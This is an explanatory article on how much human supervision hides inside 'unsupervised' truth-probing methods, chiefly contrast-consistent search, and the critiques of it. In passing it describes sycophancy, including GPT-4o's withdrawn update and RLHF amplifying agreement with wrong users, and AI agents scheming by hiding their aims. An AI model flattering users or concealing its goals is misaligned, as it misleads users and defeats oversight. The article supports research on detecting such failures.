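# How much supervision is hidden inside methods described as unsupervised or label-free

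## What counts as supervision when there are no labels

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers usually turn one into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of its output. Researchers usually test what a model has learned with questions whose answers somebody has already written down. In recent years several groups have published methods that don't use written-down answers, which they call unsupervised or label-free. Some of these methods aim at alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Others look inside a model for information that its answers leave out. People's knowledge of the right answer can still enter such a method through the choice of examples, the phrasing of a question, or a decision to keep one version and drop another. How much of this knowledge enters, and where, bears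 on whether the method would work on a problem for which people don't have it.

### Models, training and labels

Training begins with a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. A model trained only this way is called a base model. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, depending on which more closely resembles its training text.

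Post-training is the training that comes after pre-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely.

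Nobody can rate that many responses by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score them. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each response a score r so that the difference between two scores predicts the pick. In the most common version, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

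A label is a recorded correct answer for one example, such as "true" for a statement or "spam" for an email. Golden labels are the answers that come with a benchmark, a standard test set. Researchers use them to train a supervised version of a method, then compare the unsupervised version with it.

Some methods use a model's activations. Text passes through a stack of layers, and an activation is the long list of numbers the model holds at one layer for one position in the text. A probe is a small classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. Training a probe with labels is routine. A researcher might collect activations for a thousand statements marked true or false and find the weights that separate the two groups. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022)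 looked for such weights without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), requires only that a statement and its negation get opposite and confident scores. This is a form of elicitation, which means trying to get a model to use or reveal knowledge it already has.

### Why researchers want to do without labels

A stronger reason to avoid labels than their cost is that people get them wrong. According to Burns and colleagues, a model that imitates human writing may reproduce human misconceptions, and a model trained to produce what people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Raters may also mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, as the tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. The general problem of supervising a model more capable than its supervisors is called scalable oversight.

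*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI agents on 50 unpublished physics research calculations collected from experts. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was initially marked wrong on several of them. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the agent had been right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

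For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six existing benchmarks. In a set of 50 expert-written problems on condensed matter, an expert had to repair the question or the reference solution for 29 problems before they went back into use. In an undergraduate set, the auditors examined 22 cases scored as failures and traced 18 to a faulty question or reference solution and one to the model. They had picked only questions on which every attempt by a leading model had been marked wrong, so the share greatly overstates how common bad labels are. But it does show that bad labels collect among the questions that seem to defeat a strong model.

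Unlike a physics calculation, many of the judgments that alignment research needs have no answer that somebody can recheck. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a future AI agent is scheming, that is, hiding its real aims. According to the paper, human experts are likely to keep disagreeing about some such judgments even after breaking a large question into smaller ones.

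People also do poorly at some tasks that have a definite answer. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) recruited five people to read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the man's. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A base model with golden labels, which came from the bloggers' self-reported gender, reached about 80%. Prompting the model with the readers' labels did not bring out the same ability. That gap was one argument for internal coherence maximization (ICM), the paper's method for fine-tuning a model on labels it has made itself.

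Errors that raters share do more harm than random slips, because training can magnify them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. In their idealised form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward score and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In an invented example, the base model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and because raters mildly prefer agreement, the reward model scores every endorsing reply one point above every correcting one. The share of endorsing replies then rises to 40% with β at 1 and 65% with β at 2.

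OpenAI may have seen this effect in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model was noticeably sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this signal probably contributed, but it changed several other things at the same time, so the episode doesn't isolate the signal's effect.

A method that used no human labels would escape these errors, provided that it also did without the human judgment behind them.

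### A test for supervision

An input to a method is supervision if it would have been different had its author known nothing about the target. The target is whatever the method should detect or bring about, such as truth or spam. Supervision is hidden when a method uses it but is described as needing none. People choose everything about a learning system, so under a looser definition everything would be supervision and the word would no longer distinguish one method from another. *Position* (Lao, 2026) takes up this objection for computer vision.

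Suppose an engineer is building a spam filter. She processes messages in batches of 64 and copies the learning rate from a manual. Neither choice counts as supervision, because someone who had never heard of spam would have done the same. She also leaves newsletters out of her data because she knows that people disagree about whether they are spam. That choice does count as supervision, even though she hasn't labelled any messages.

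In doubtful cases, applying the test means arguing about what an ignorant author would have done, since nobody can rerun history with one. The test also doesn't measure the amount of supervision, so a glance at one message and ten thousand labels both count. It even counts the text that the base model learned from, since people who knew about spam wrote some of it, which seems to make every method that uses a base model supervised. Methods that start from the same base model all inherit the same text, however, so a comparison between them only needs to note it once. The text matters again when the target is something that nobody has written about.

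Kinds of supervision differ in how much a person must know to supply them. Labeling a particular message as spam requires the most knowledge, because somebody has to be able to judge that message. Choosing which concept to look for requires less. An engineer who decides that her filter should find spam and not rudeness needs to understand the concept and have some way to specify it, but she doesn't need to be able to settle hard cases. Similarly, a person who knows no physics can ask a model which of two physics claims is true.

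The remaining kind of supervision is a general assumption about the data, for instance that about half the messages are spam, or that two copies of one message deserve the same verdict. Such an assumption doesn't label any single message, but much of a method's success can still depend on it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) observe that the datasets used to test label-free methods often have three convenient properties: true and false examples are equally common, every example has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more strongly than truth in the model's activations or predictions. They built datasets that lacked these properties, and none of the methods they tried did reliably well.

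Automation can hide the most demanding kind of supervision. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods into five levels by what people must keep supplying while training runs. At the lowest level, people supply a target for every training example. Higher up they supply reusable criteria, then only tasks and environments, and at the top little more than goals, safety limits and oversight. A program that checks a model's arithmetic against an answer key runs unattended, but the survey puts it at the lowest level because every new problem needs a new answer in the key. The levels don't account for what people supply at the start, so a method can rank high and still contain a lot of hidden supervision.

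### Where supervision enters

An entry point is a step in a method where supervision enters. To see how many there can be, suppose the engineer builds her email filter without labels. She shows a base model each email followed by a question about it, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then trains a probe to give the two versions opposite scores.

| Entry point | How knowledge of spam gets into the filter |
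|---|---|
| Earlier training of the model | The base model's training text included years of forum posts in which people quoted spam and complained about it. |
| Choice and balance of examples | She takes half her messages from the inbox and half from the junk folder, so that spam and ordinary mail are about equally common. |
| Wording of prompts | She asks "Is this an unwanted advertisement?" because an earlier wording, "Is this message unusual?", picked out birthday greetings. |
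| Contrast pairs | She makes the two versions of each email differ only in the answer to a question about spam, which tells the probe what sort of difference to look for. |
| Rules or principles | She adds a rule that a message asking for bank details is suspicious. |
| Selection of layers and settings | She tries the probe on all 32 layers of the model and keeps the layer that catches the most spam she recognises. |
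| Orientation | The probe sorts the mail into two unnamed heaps, and she opens three messages to see which heap is the spam. |
| Evaluation | She builds twenty filters, scores them on 200 messages that she has marked by hand, and releases the best. |

Label balance is the share of examples whose correct answer is positive, which for a spam filter is the share of messages that are spam. A contrast pair is two texts that differ in only one chosen way. A contrastive direction is a direction in a model's activation space that a researcher computes from the differences within many such pairs. Orientation is the choice of which side of a two-way classifier means "true" or, for the filter, "spam". It takes only one bit of information for the whole filter, but without it the filter is as likely to delete the good mail as the spam.

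Measuring a finished filter doesn't change it. But if the engineer picks among twenty filters by their scores on her 200 marked messages, she has used those messages to build the product, even if she trained none of the filters on them.

Published work contains the same steps. Canavan and colleagues took activations for their probes from the layer where CCS had performed best on a set of mathematics problems. For the fully unsupervised probes, they chose the orientation that best ranked true statements above false ones. Both choices depend on labels, which someone with a real unlabelled problem would not have. Their paper is a stress test, and the methods fell short even with this help, which makes the negative results more convincing. In a paper reporting success, the same choices would weaken the claim.

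### Two senses of "unseen failure"

Many researchers hope that label-free methods will catch failures nobody has seen, a phrase that covers two different situations. One is an unseen instance of a known failure, such as a lottery scam that arrives tomorrow. Nobody has labelled that message, but people have older examples and know what question to ask. One of the experiments by Canavan and colleagues is of this sort. They gave their methods a training set of only safe sequences of computer commands, then tested whether the methods could pick out malicious ones. The researchers still knew what an attack was, wrote a prompt asking whether the commands looked suspicious, and used labelled attacks to score the results.

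The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 was also a known kind of failure, though less well covered by tests. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in the model for some time, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it, but the release process included no test for it. The existing tests gave good results, users in a small trial liked the model, and the only warning came from a few expert testers who found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI could respond by adding a sycophancy test because it knew what to measure.

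An unknown failure is a kind of misbehaviour for which nobody has examples, a name or a test. For example, a sender might write only polite, harmless emails and use the automatic replies to work out which offices will be empty in August. Until somebody thinks of this, the engineer has no reason to ask about it and can't write a contrast pair for it. Her filter might even group those emails together, but she would open three, find nothing wrong, and let the whole group through.

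## Contrast-consistent search: a truth probe trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a language model and a list of yes-no questions and produces a probe that answers the questions from the model's activations. Burns and colleagues call it purely unsupervised, and the training step uses no answers. It relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. They expected few features other than truth to behave that way inside a model. But they used labels before training, to prepare the questions, and again afterward, to work out which of the probe's two outputs meant "yes".

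### How the method works

CCS turns a question such as "Is a cat a mammal?" into a contrast pair by writing it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other false, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves its activation at the last position of each.

These two activations differ in at least two ways. Only one of the texts is true, and one ends in "Yes" while the other ends in "No". A probe that recognised only the last word would give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0. Its outputs would be perfectly consistent but have nothing to do with truth. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each of them, then does the same separately for the "No" texts. After this step, called mean normalisation, both groups centre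 on zero and the last word no longer separates them.

The probe, a weighted sum plus a constant, then turns each normalised activation into a probability. Call its output p(Yes) for the text that ends in "Yes" and p(No) for the other. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = (p(Yes) + p(No) − 1)² + min(p(Yes), p(No))²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would satisfy it. The second term, the confidence loss, rules that out by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone either, because a probe that answered 0 to everything would satisfy it.

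| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A probe that ignores the text and always gives the same probability p has a loss of (2p − 1)² + p². This is smallest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2, so a probe needs a loss below 0.2 to do better than one that ignores the text. The probes in the first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so a probe that gets every answer right can look as good in training as one that gets every answer wrong.

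To answer a question, CCS averages p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. In the third row the average is 0.55, so the answer is a narrow "yes", even though the probe rated both a statement and its negation as probably true. The average is above 0.5 whenever p(Yes) is higher than p(No), so a badly inconsistent probe can still answer correctly.

### What Burns and colleagues found

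The experiments covered six models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a review, sorting news by topic, choosing the likelier ending of a story and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They phrased each dataset's questions in 8 to 13 ways, nine on average.

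*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compares CCS with zero-shot prompting and with an ordinary supervised probe on the same activations. Zero-shot prompting asks the model the question directly and takes the answer it assigns the higher probability. The calibrated version shifts the cut-off so that the answers split evenly between the two options. The paper treats the supervised probe's performance as an upper bound.

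| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by four points on average. Without T5, the lead would be just under two points. The average excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions.

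The result closest to the paper's purpose comes from a test in which a model was led to give more wrong answers. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before the real question, including one saying that telescopes work by emitting eye beams. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can recover information that a model's answers leave out, but the evidence is thin. UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models whose accuracy dropped much with the absurd text, and text with correct answers affected models in much the same way. UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating falsehoods.

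### The supervision around the training step

Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that each answer was correct about half the time, which requires knowing the answers. The calibrated baseline benefits from the same knowledge, because its cut-off assumes an even split. That assumption raised zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, a gain about as large as CCS's entire lead over the calibrated baseline.

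The news and encyclopedia datasets used labels more directly. Burns and colleagues built each question by pairing the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone without labels would have to choose both topics at random, and the pair would include the correct one half the time for the news dataset, which has four topics, but only one time in seven for the encyclopedia dataset, which has fourteen. Both answers to most encyclopedia questions would then be false, and the logic behind CCS would no longer apply to those questions.

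The wording of the questions also carries knowledge, though of a less demanding kind. Most of it came from a public collection of prompts written by people for these tasks. A film review, for example, came with a question about its sentiment, specifying which of the review's many properties mattered. For most experiments, the researchers averaged over all the phrasings. The exception was a test of how little data CCS needs, where they used the phrasing with the highest zero-shot accuracy on each dataset. They report that a single contrast pair is sometimes enough, but choosing the phrasing required a labelled dataset.

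Several of the models had also learned from labels before the experiments. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on question answering, including one of the ten test datasets. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on labelled examples of whether one sentence follows from another, because the zero-shot comparison required it. This training could make truth easier to detect in a model's activations. GPT-J, trained only to predict text, had the lowest CCS accuracy of the six.

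On product reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy with a DeBERTa model that hadn't had this labelled fine-tuning, nearly the same as with the fine-tuned version. Using the model's outputs directly gave only 71.6%. This is one fairly easy dataset, but it shows that CCS doesn't always need labelled fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues could have used labels for other choices but didn't, so these steps would also work on a truly unlabelled problem. They trained each probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest unsupervised loss. By default they read the last layer. For encoder-decoder models, they used the half that generally gave the lower loss.

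### Deciding which side means "true"

The loss is the same for a probe and its mirror image, which swaps true and false, so it can't determine which orientation is correct. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy on each test set under both orientations and reported the higher figure. On 400 questions, this would raise the average score of a probe that is guessing only to about 52%, but it can determine whether a probe that separates true from false well is reported as 95% or 5% accurate.

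It also weakens another of the paper's findings. CCS probes trained on one dataset often did well on others, which the researchers took as a sign of a general representation of truth. But if they chose the orientation separately for each test set, as their description suggests, a probe whose high outputs meant "true" for reviews and "false" for stories would have scored just as well as one whose outputs meant the same thing for both.

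Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find the probe's orientation without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Cats are fish" on opposite sides. One must be true and the other false, so "Paris is in France and cats are fish" must be false, and the side it falls on is the false side. This requires only the meaning of "and", which is a general assumption rather than a label for any example.

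However, the probe has to work on combined statements, which the original experiments didn't test. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, report using this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. But a blog post, *ccs on compound sentences*, reports after about 500 evaluations that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to carry over to compound ones in Llama 2 70B, though there was some transfer in Llama 3 70B.

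Most researchers still use labels. The hallucination benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) chooses among CCS runs by unsupervised loss, then uses its training labels to decide whether to flip the score. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a maintained software package for the method, avoids ambiguity about the score's direction with Platt scaling, which applies a slope and an offset to the probe's score. A negative slope flips the score. Platt scaling usually fits both numbers to labelled examples.

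Orienting the probe takes little supervision. With a probe that is 70% accurate, one labelled question gives the right orientation 70% of the time, a majority vote over nine questions gives it 90% of the time, and a vote over 25 gives it 98% of the time. People can usually label 25 easy questions and hope that the orientation holds for hard ones, but they need some questions of the relevant kind that they can answer.

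### Why unbalanced questions cause trouble

The balanced datasets matter because of the normalisation step. For each question, the gap is how much higher the "Yes" text scores than the "No" text along the probe's direction, and CCS answers "yes" when the gap is positive. Subtracting the two averages from the activations also subtracts the average gap from every gap. This is meant to remove the influence of the last word, but if "yes" and "no" are not correct equally often, the average gap also contains information about truth.

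In the following invented example, the last word has no influence at all, so any change to the gaps is damage.

| Correct answers | Gaps before | Average | Gaps after | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, No, No | +4, +1, −2, −3 | 0 | +4, +1, −2, −3 | 4 of 4 |
| Yes, No, No, No | +2, −1, −3, −4 | −1.5 | +3.5, +0.5, −1.5, −2.5 | 3 of 4 |
| No, No, No, No | −1, −2, −4, −5 | −3 | +2, +1, −1, −2 | 2 of 4 |

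In the second row, the weakest "no" turns into a "yes". In the third, normalisation makes half the answers "yes" although none should be, which is no better than guessing. With real data, the average gap reflects both the last word and the label balance, and without labels there is no simple way to separate the two effects.

Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed the problem while trying to replicate the original results. Using some of the same models and datasets, they removed questions with one of the two answers to create the imbalance they wanted. On IMDB, a film review dataset, CCS became considerably worse once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. On some datasets, CCS still performed surprisingly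 well despite the imbalance.

On IMDB, both accuracy and AUROC fell. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Subtracting the same amount from every gap hardly changes the ranking, so the fall in AUROC suggests that CCS learned a worse direction, in addition to the shift in cut-off.

CCS can therefore work with moderately imbalanced data, at least on these datasets. Safety researchers have in mind uses where the data would be much more imbalanced. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether a plan written by an AI would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "no". To balance such a dataset, somebody would first have to find the catastrophic plans. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues also found label-free methods unreliable under some conditions, including imbalance.

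### How much the training objective adds

Most of the accuracy of CCS seems to come from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss it is named after. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. They subtracted one normalised activation in each pair from the other, ran PCA on the differences, and split the questions into two groups by whether their differences were positive or negative along the top direction. This method was 70.1% accurate, which is 98% of the accuracy of CCS, without using the consistency or confidence loss.

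EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023 and published the outcome in 2024, explains why PCA does so well. Let A be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and B the score of the "No" text. PCA looks for the direction that maximises the variance of A − B, and

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The first two terms, the variances of A and B, are large when scores spread widely, which resembles confidence. The last term, minus twice their covariance, is large when A and B move in opposite directions, which resembles consistency. Suppose A is +1 for one question and −1 for another. If B is −1 and +1, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If B is also +1 and −1, it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Taking differences within contrast pairs thus brings in much of what the CCS loss rewards. It also makes the result depend heavily on the person who builds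 the pairs, because that person decides how the two texts should differ.

EleutherAI's successor to contrast-consistent search added a term that encourages the probe to give paraphrases the same score, and an optional term that uses labels. EleutherAI tested it on Quirky Models, a benchmark whose models were fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. Averaged over all layers, the best combinations of terms reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a simple method that used only labels and 0.611 for a method close to PCA. Including the negation-consistency term lowered this average. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

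But PCA isn't always an adequate substitute for CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, compared the two methods on nine datasets using Llama-2-7b. When they read the activation at the answer itself, PCA's accuracy was close to that of a typical CCS run on most datasets. When they read it at the full stop after the answer, PCA's accuracy fell to 51–56% on three datasets where CCS stayed above 90%. On those three, the second or fourth principal component separated true from false with at least 92% accuracy, but identifying that component would have required labels or something like the CCS loss.

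In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured how much training contributes by testing probes with random weights. These averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, far above the 50% that readers might assume as a baseline. Choosing the probe's orientation helps, because a probe that is 25% accurate becomes 75% accurate when flipped, but this can't create the separation between true and false texts. Their activations must already differ enough for many arbitrary directions to partly distinguish them.

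Burns agreed in the comments that later work should use random probes as a baseline. He thought Roger understated the improvement, since raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Roger had used only two models, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%.

A second experiment tested whether CCS finds one particular direction. Roger trained twenty probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. With UnifiedQA and all the datasets combined, accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and declined only slightly over the whole series. Mixtures of these directions often work too. If each of the twenty can be in or out of the mixture, there are 2²⁰ candidates, about a million, and choosing among them takes at least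 20 bits of information. A yes-no label supplies at most one bit, so by this argument, identifying the direction that matches what the model "believes" would take at least 20 well-chosen labels, in addition to the single bit for orientation.

Burns replied that there may be no need to choose among the twenty probes. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can divide two well-separated clusters, and they can all sort the questions in the same way. He pointed to another of Roger's results, in which removing just the one direction from the average false statement to the average true one reduced every probe's accuracy to about 50%. Burns thought this suggested that the probes capture a single truth-like feature in slightly different ways.

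Burns has the stronger argument for questions like those in the tests, because two probes that are each 91% accurate can disagree on at most 18% of them. That limit doesn't apply to new kinds of questions, and neither side tested whether the twenty probes would still agree on those. People would also lack the labels to choose between the probes on such questions.

Roger also found that the trained probes were less consistent on held-out questions than on their training data. The held-out loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. It was this high because the probes often rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false. Accuracy stayed high because the answer depends only on which text scores higher. Burns considered accuracy more important than loss, and noted that an unsupervised method can include the questions of interest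 in its training data. That works for a fixed list of questions but would be awkward for a monitor that has to judge a model's outputs as they arrive.

### What later work changed

Later work showed that the choice of layer matters more than the original experiments implied. When Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much worse on GPT-J's last layer but did better eight layers earlier. A supervised probe was unaffected. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) tested probes at every layer of several newer models to detect which of two answers a model prefers. The unsupervised probes were only moderately better than chance in some layers and then jumped to much higher scores. Finding the best layer by its score requires labels. Wen and colleagues, who compared CCS with their own method, reported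 its accuracy at the best layer and in the better orientation. Even with both advantages, CCS reached 67% on school mathematics, 63% on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 53% on judging which of two replies is better.

Other researchers have applied CCS to new targets and added new supervision in the process. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use it to study whether 16 models internally distinguish harmful statements from safe ones. They describe the approach as needing no labelled supervision. They built datasets of paired statements, one harmful and one safe, trained CCS probes on them, and computed two measures of how coherently a probe treats the members of a pair. Neither measure depends on which member is harmful, so the measures themselves need no labels. But someone had to judge what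 counts as harmful in order to write the pairs. And for the main check of whether the measures are meaningful, they kept only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, which they could compute only from the labels. On the two main datasets, about half the layers of the larger models and 19% of those of the smaller models passed this filter.

To study the CCS loss, Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starting points on each dataset. The results were stable on some datasets and erratic on others, with accuracy on one set of sentence pairs ranging from 49% to 90%. They then removed one half of the loss at a time on the five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. Preventing the trivial answer of 0.5 by other means didn't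 make up for the missing confidence term. They found that this term also steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can settle on a direction along which the activations hardly vary, where every probability is near 0.5 and the two probabilities in each pair always add up to about one.

This led them to look instead for a direction along which the sum of the two activations in a pair is small relative to how much the activations vary. This is an eigenvalue problem, a standard linear algebra calculation with an exact solution, so it needs no random starting point. The new version matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was stable, and usually landed between the best and worst CCS runs where CCS was erratic.

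The calculation also returns a list of directions ranked by eigenvalue, which indicates how strongly the paired texts contrast along each direction. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. This check requires no labels, and the datasets that failed it were the ones on which CCS had been unreliable.

One of these was COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS rarely did better than guessing on it. Schouten and Bloem read the examples that scored highest and lowest along the first direction and saw that it tracked sentiment: "His guests went hungry" was at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. The eigenvalues had shown, without labels, that the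 pairs differed in more than one way, but Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to recognise the first difference as sentiment and use COPA's answer key to establish that the second was truth.

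## Why consistency alone does not pick out the truth

CCS relies on the expectation that few features besides truth are consistent across negation. The sentiment direction that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA is one exception, and the problem is general. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. They also showed that trained probes sometimes pick up features unrelated to the right answer.

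### Every set of answers has a perfect probe

Theorem 1 concerns an arbitrary feature h, meaning any rule that assigns each question a 0 or a 1. Take the probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Substituting these outputs into the loss gives

consistency loss = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. The average of p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) determines the answer, and it equals (h + h)/2 = h. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, and its answers reproduce h.

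For example, let h be 1 if a question contains the letter "c" and 0 if it doesn't.

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(Yes) | p(No) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a cat a mammal? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is iron a metal? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The wrong answer about iron adds nothing to the loss. Three questions have 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers, and for each set, some probe gives those answers with zero loss.

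A real probe never quite reaches zero loss, because its outputs always lie strictly between 0 and 1. Theorem 2 covers these imperfect probes by showing that any probe can be altered to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, both of its outputs are replaced with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from one, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss would change slightly, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry, and their version of the confidence loss stays the same. A low loss by itself is therefore no evidence that a probe has found the truth.

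The theorems prove only that such probes exist. CCS normally uses a linear probe, and perhaps no weighted sum of activations can detect whether a question contains a "c". Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Whether CCS finds truth is therefore an empirical question about what training tends to find. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added that the burden of proof should be on anyone who expects linear probes to find knowledge without also finding many other things.

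### What the probes found

To see what training finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to the texts. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means, which sorts the differences within contrast pairs into two clusters, on three of the datasets from the original CCS experiments. The models were Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and T5-11B with and without fine-tuning to follow instructions. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

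In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods had classified film reviews well using Chinchilla's activations, but with the added words their accuracy on sentiment was 50%. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and a substantial share of CCS runs did so perfectly. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment. The instruction-tuned model was more resistant to the effect, and PCA and k-means still found the right answer on a topic-classification dataset.

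A CCS probe that merely recognised "Banana" would have a high consistency loss, because both texts in a pair share the same added word and would get the same output. In the comments on the Farquhar and colleagues post, one of the researchers explained that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer. If we code "Banana" and "positive" as +1 and "Shed" and "negative" as −1, the combination is the product of the two numbers, which takes opposite values within each pair, as the loss requires. The product is +1 for half of the texts that end in "positive" and −1 for the other half, so it averages zero, and the same is true of the "negative" texts. Mean normalisation subtracts only averages, so it leaves the product unchanged.

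Truth has the same structure, since a text is true when the review's sentiment matches the stated answer. Stronger normalisation therefore probably couldn't remove the "Banana" combination without also removing the truth. The researcher had seen signs of such combinations in plots of activations, but said it was speculation that models generally represent them.

The second experiment used an opinion instead of random words. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment, although the instruction-tuned model showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her view several times. The prompt is rather leading, because a speaker who copies Alice would give her answer. Farquhar and colleagues also point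 out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion.

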